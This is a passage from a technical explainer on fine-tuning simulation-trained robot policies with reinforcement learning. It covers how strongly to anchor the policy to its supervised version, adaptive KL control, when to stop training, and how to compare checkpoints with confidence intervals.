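Having an anchor may matter more than tuning its strength exactly. When Shi and colleagues varied λ on two tasks, every value they tried produced a better policy than the supervised one. A reasonable approach is to train with a few widely spaced strengths, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and compare the results on the real task. Choosing by simulated score won't work, because the weakest anchor usually scores highest.

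A developer can also fix the distance instead of the price. Lambert describes a controller from early work on language models that adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target. It computes the relative error

e = (measured divergence − target) / target

limits e to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 15, β grows by 2%, so it takes about 35 such updates to double. Runs with different random seeds then end at a similar distance from the supervised policy, which makes them easier to compare.

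Many recent language-model recipes have no KL penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Kimi's developers don't use one either. In a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert worked on, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version had none. Lambert attributes this to rewards that a program can verify being much harder to over-optimise than the scores of a learned reward model. That reasoning applies to a coding task with an accurate sandbox and tests, but not to a verified reward from an inaccurate simulator, where a program can correctly confirm that a simulated drawer opened even though the real one would have stayed shut.

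Where the anchor applies can matter as much as how strong it is. If a robot's supervised policy works well on real images but poorly on simulated ones, a strong anchor on real recordings protects the good behavior, and a weak anchor on simulated images leaves the policy room to learn. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that preserving a poor policy can prevent improvement, so a supervised policy that is poor everywhere needs a weak anchor.

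### When to stop and when to keep the supervised policy

An anchor slows harmful changes but may not prevent them, so the developer also needs a rule for ending the run. The simplest rule is to save checkpoints at fixed intervals, test them on the real task and stop when performance declines. Early drops can reverse, so it is better to wait for two or three poor results in a row before stopping, unless the decline is large enough to be dangerous.

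Shi and colleagues stopped training when simulated success levelled off, which takes much less work than testing in the real world. They could justify this because simulated and real success had generally risen together when they checked. Without a similar check, a plateau in the simulator shows only that the policy has stopped improving there. Real performance may already have declined, as Yin and colleagues found.

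Picking the checkpoint with the best real results overestimates how good it is, just as picking by simulated score does. If six checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60% and the developer tests each one 25 times, the best will score about 72% on average. The developer should retest the chosen checkpoint on new attempts, alongside the supervised policy, before deciding which to use.

That final comparison may be inconclusive. If the supervised policy succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts and the RL policy in 70 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 23. With 200 attempts each at the same success rates, it runs from a gain of about 1 point to a gain of 19. If a decline and a missed improvement would be equally bad, the developer should use whichever policy scored higher. If a decline would be much worse, as with a robot that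 already works beside people, the developer should keep the supervised policy until the whole interval is above zero.

A developer can also keep both policies if the system can tell which one to use in a given situation. For example, if further tests confirmed that RL had made Fei and colleagues' robot worse with carrots, the robot could use the supervised policy for carrots and the RL policy for everything else.
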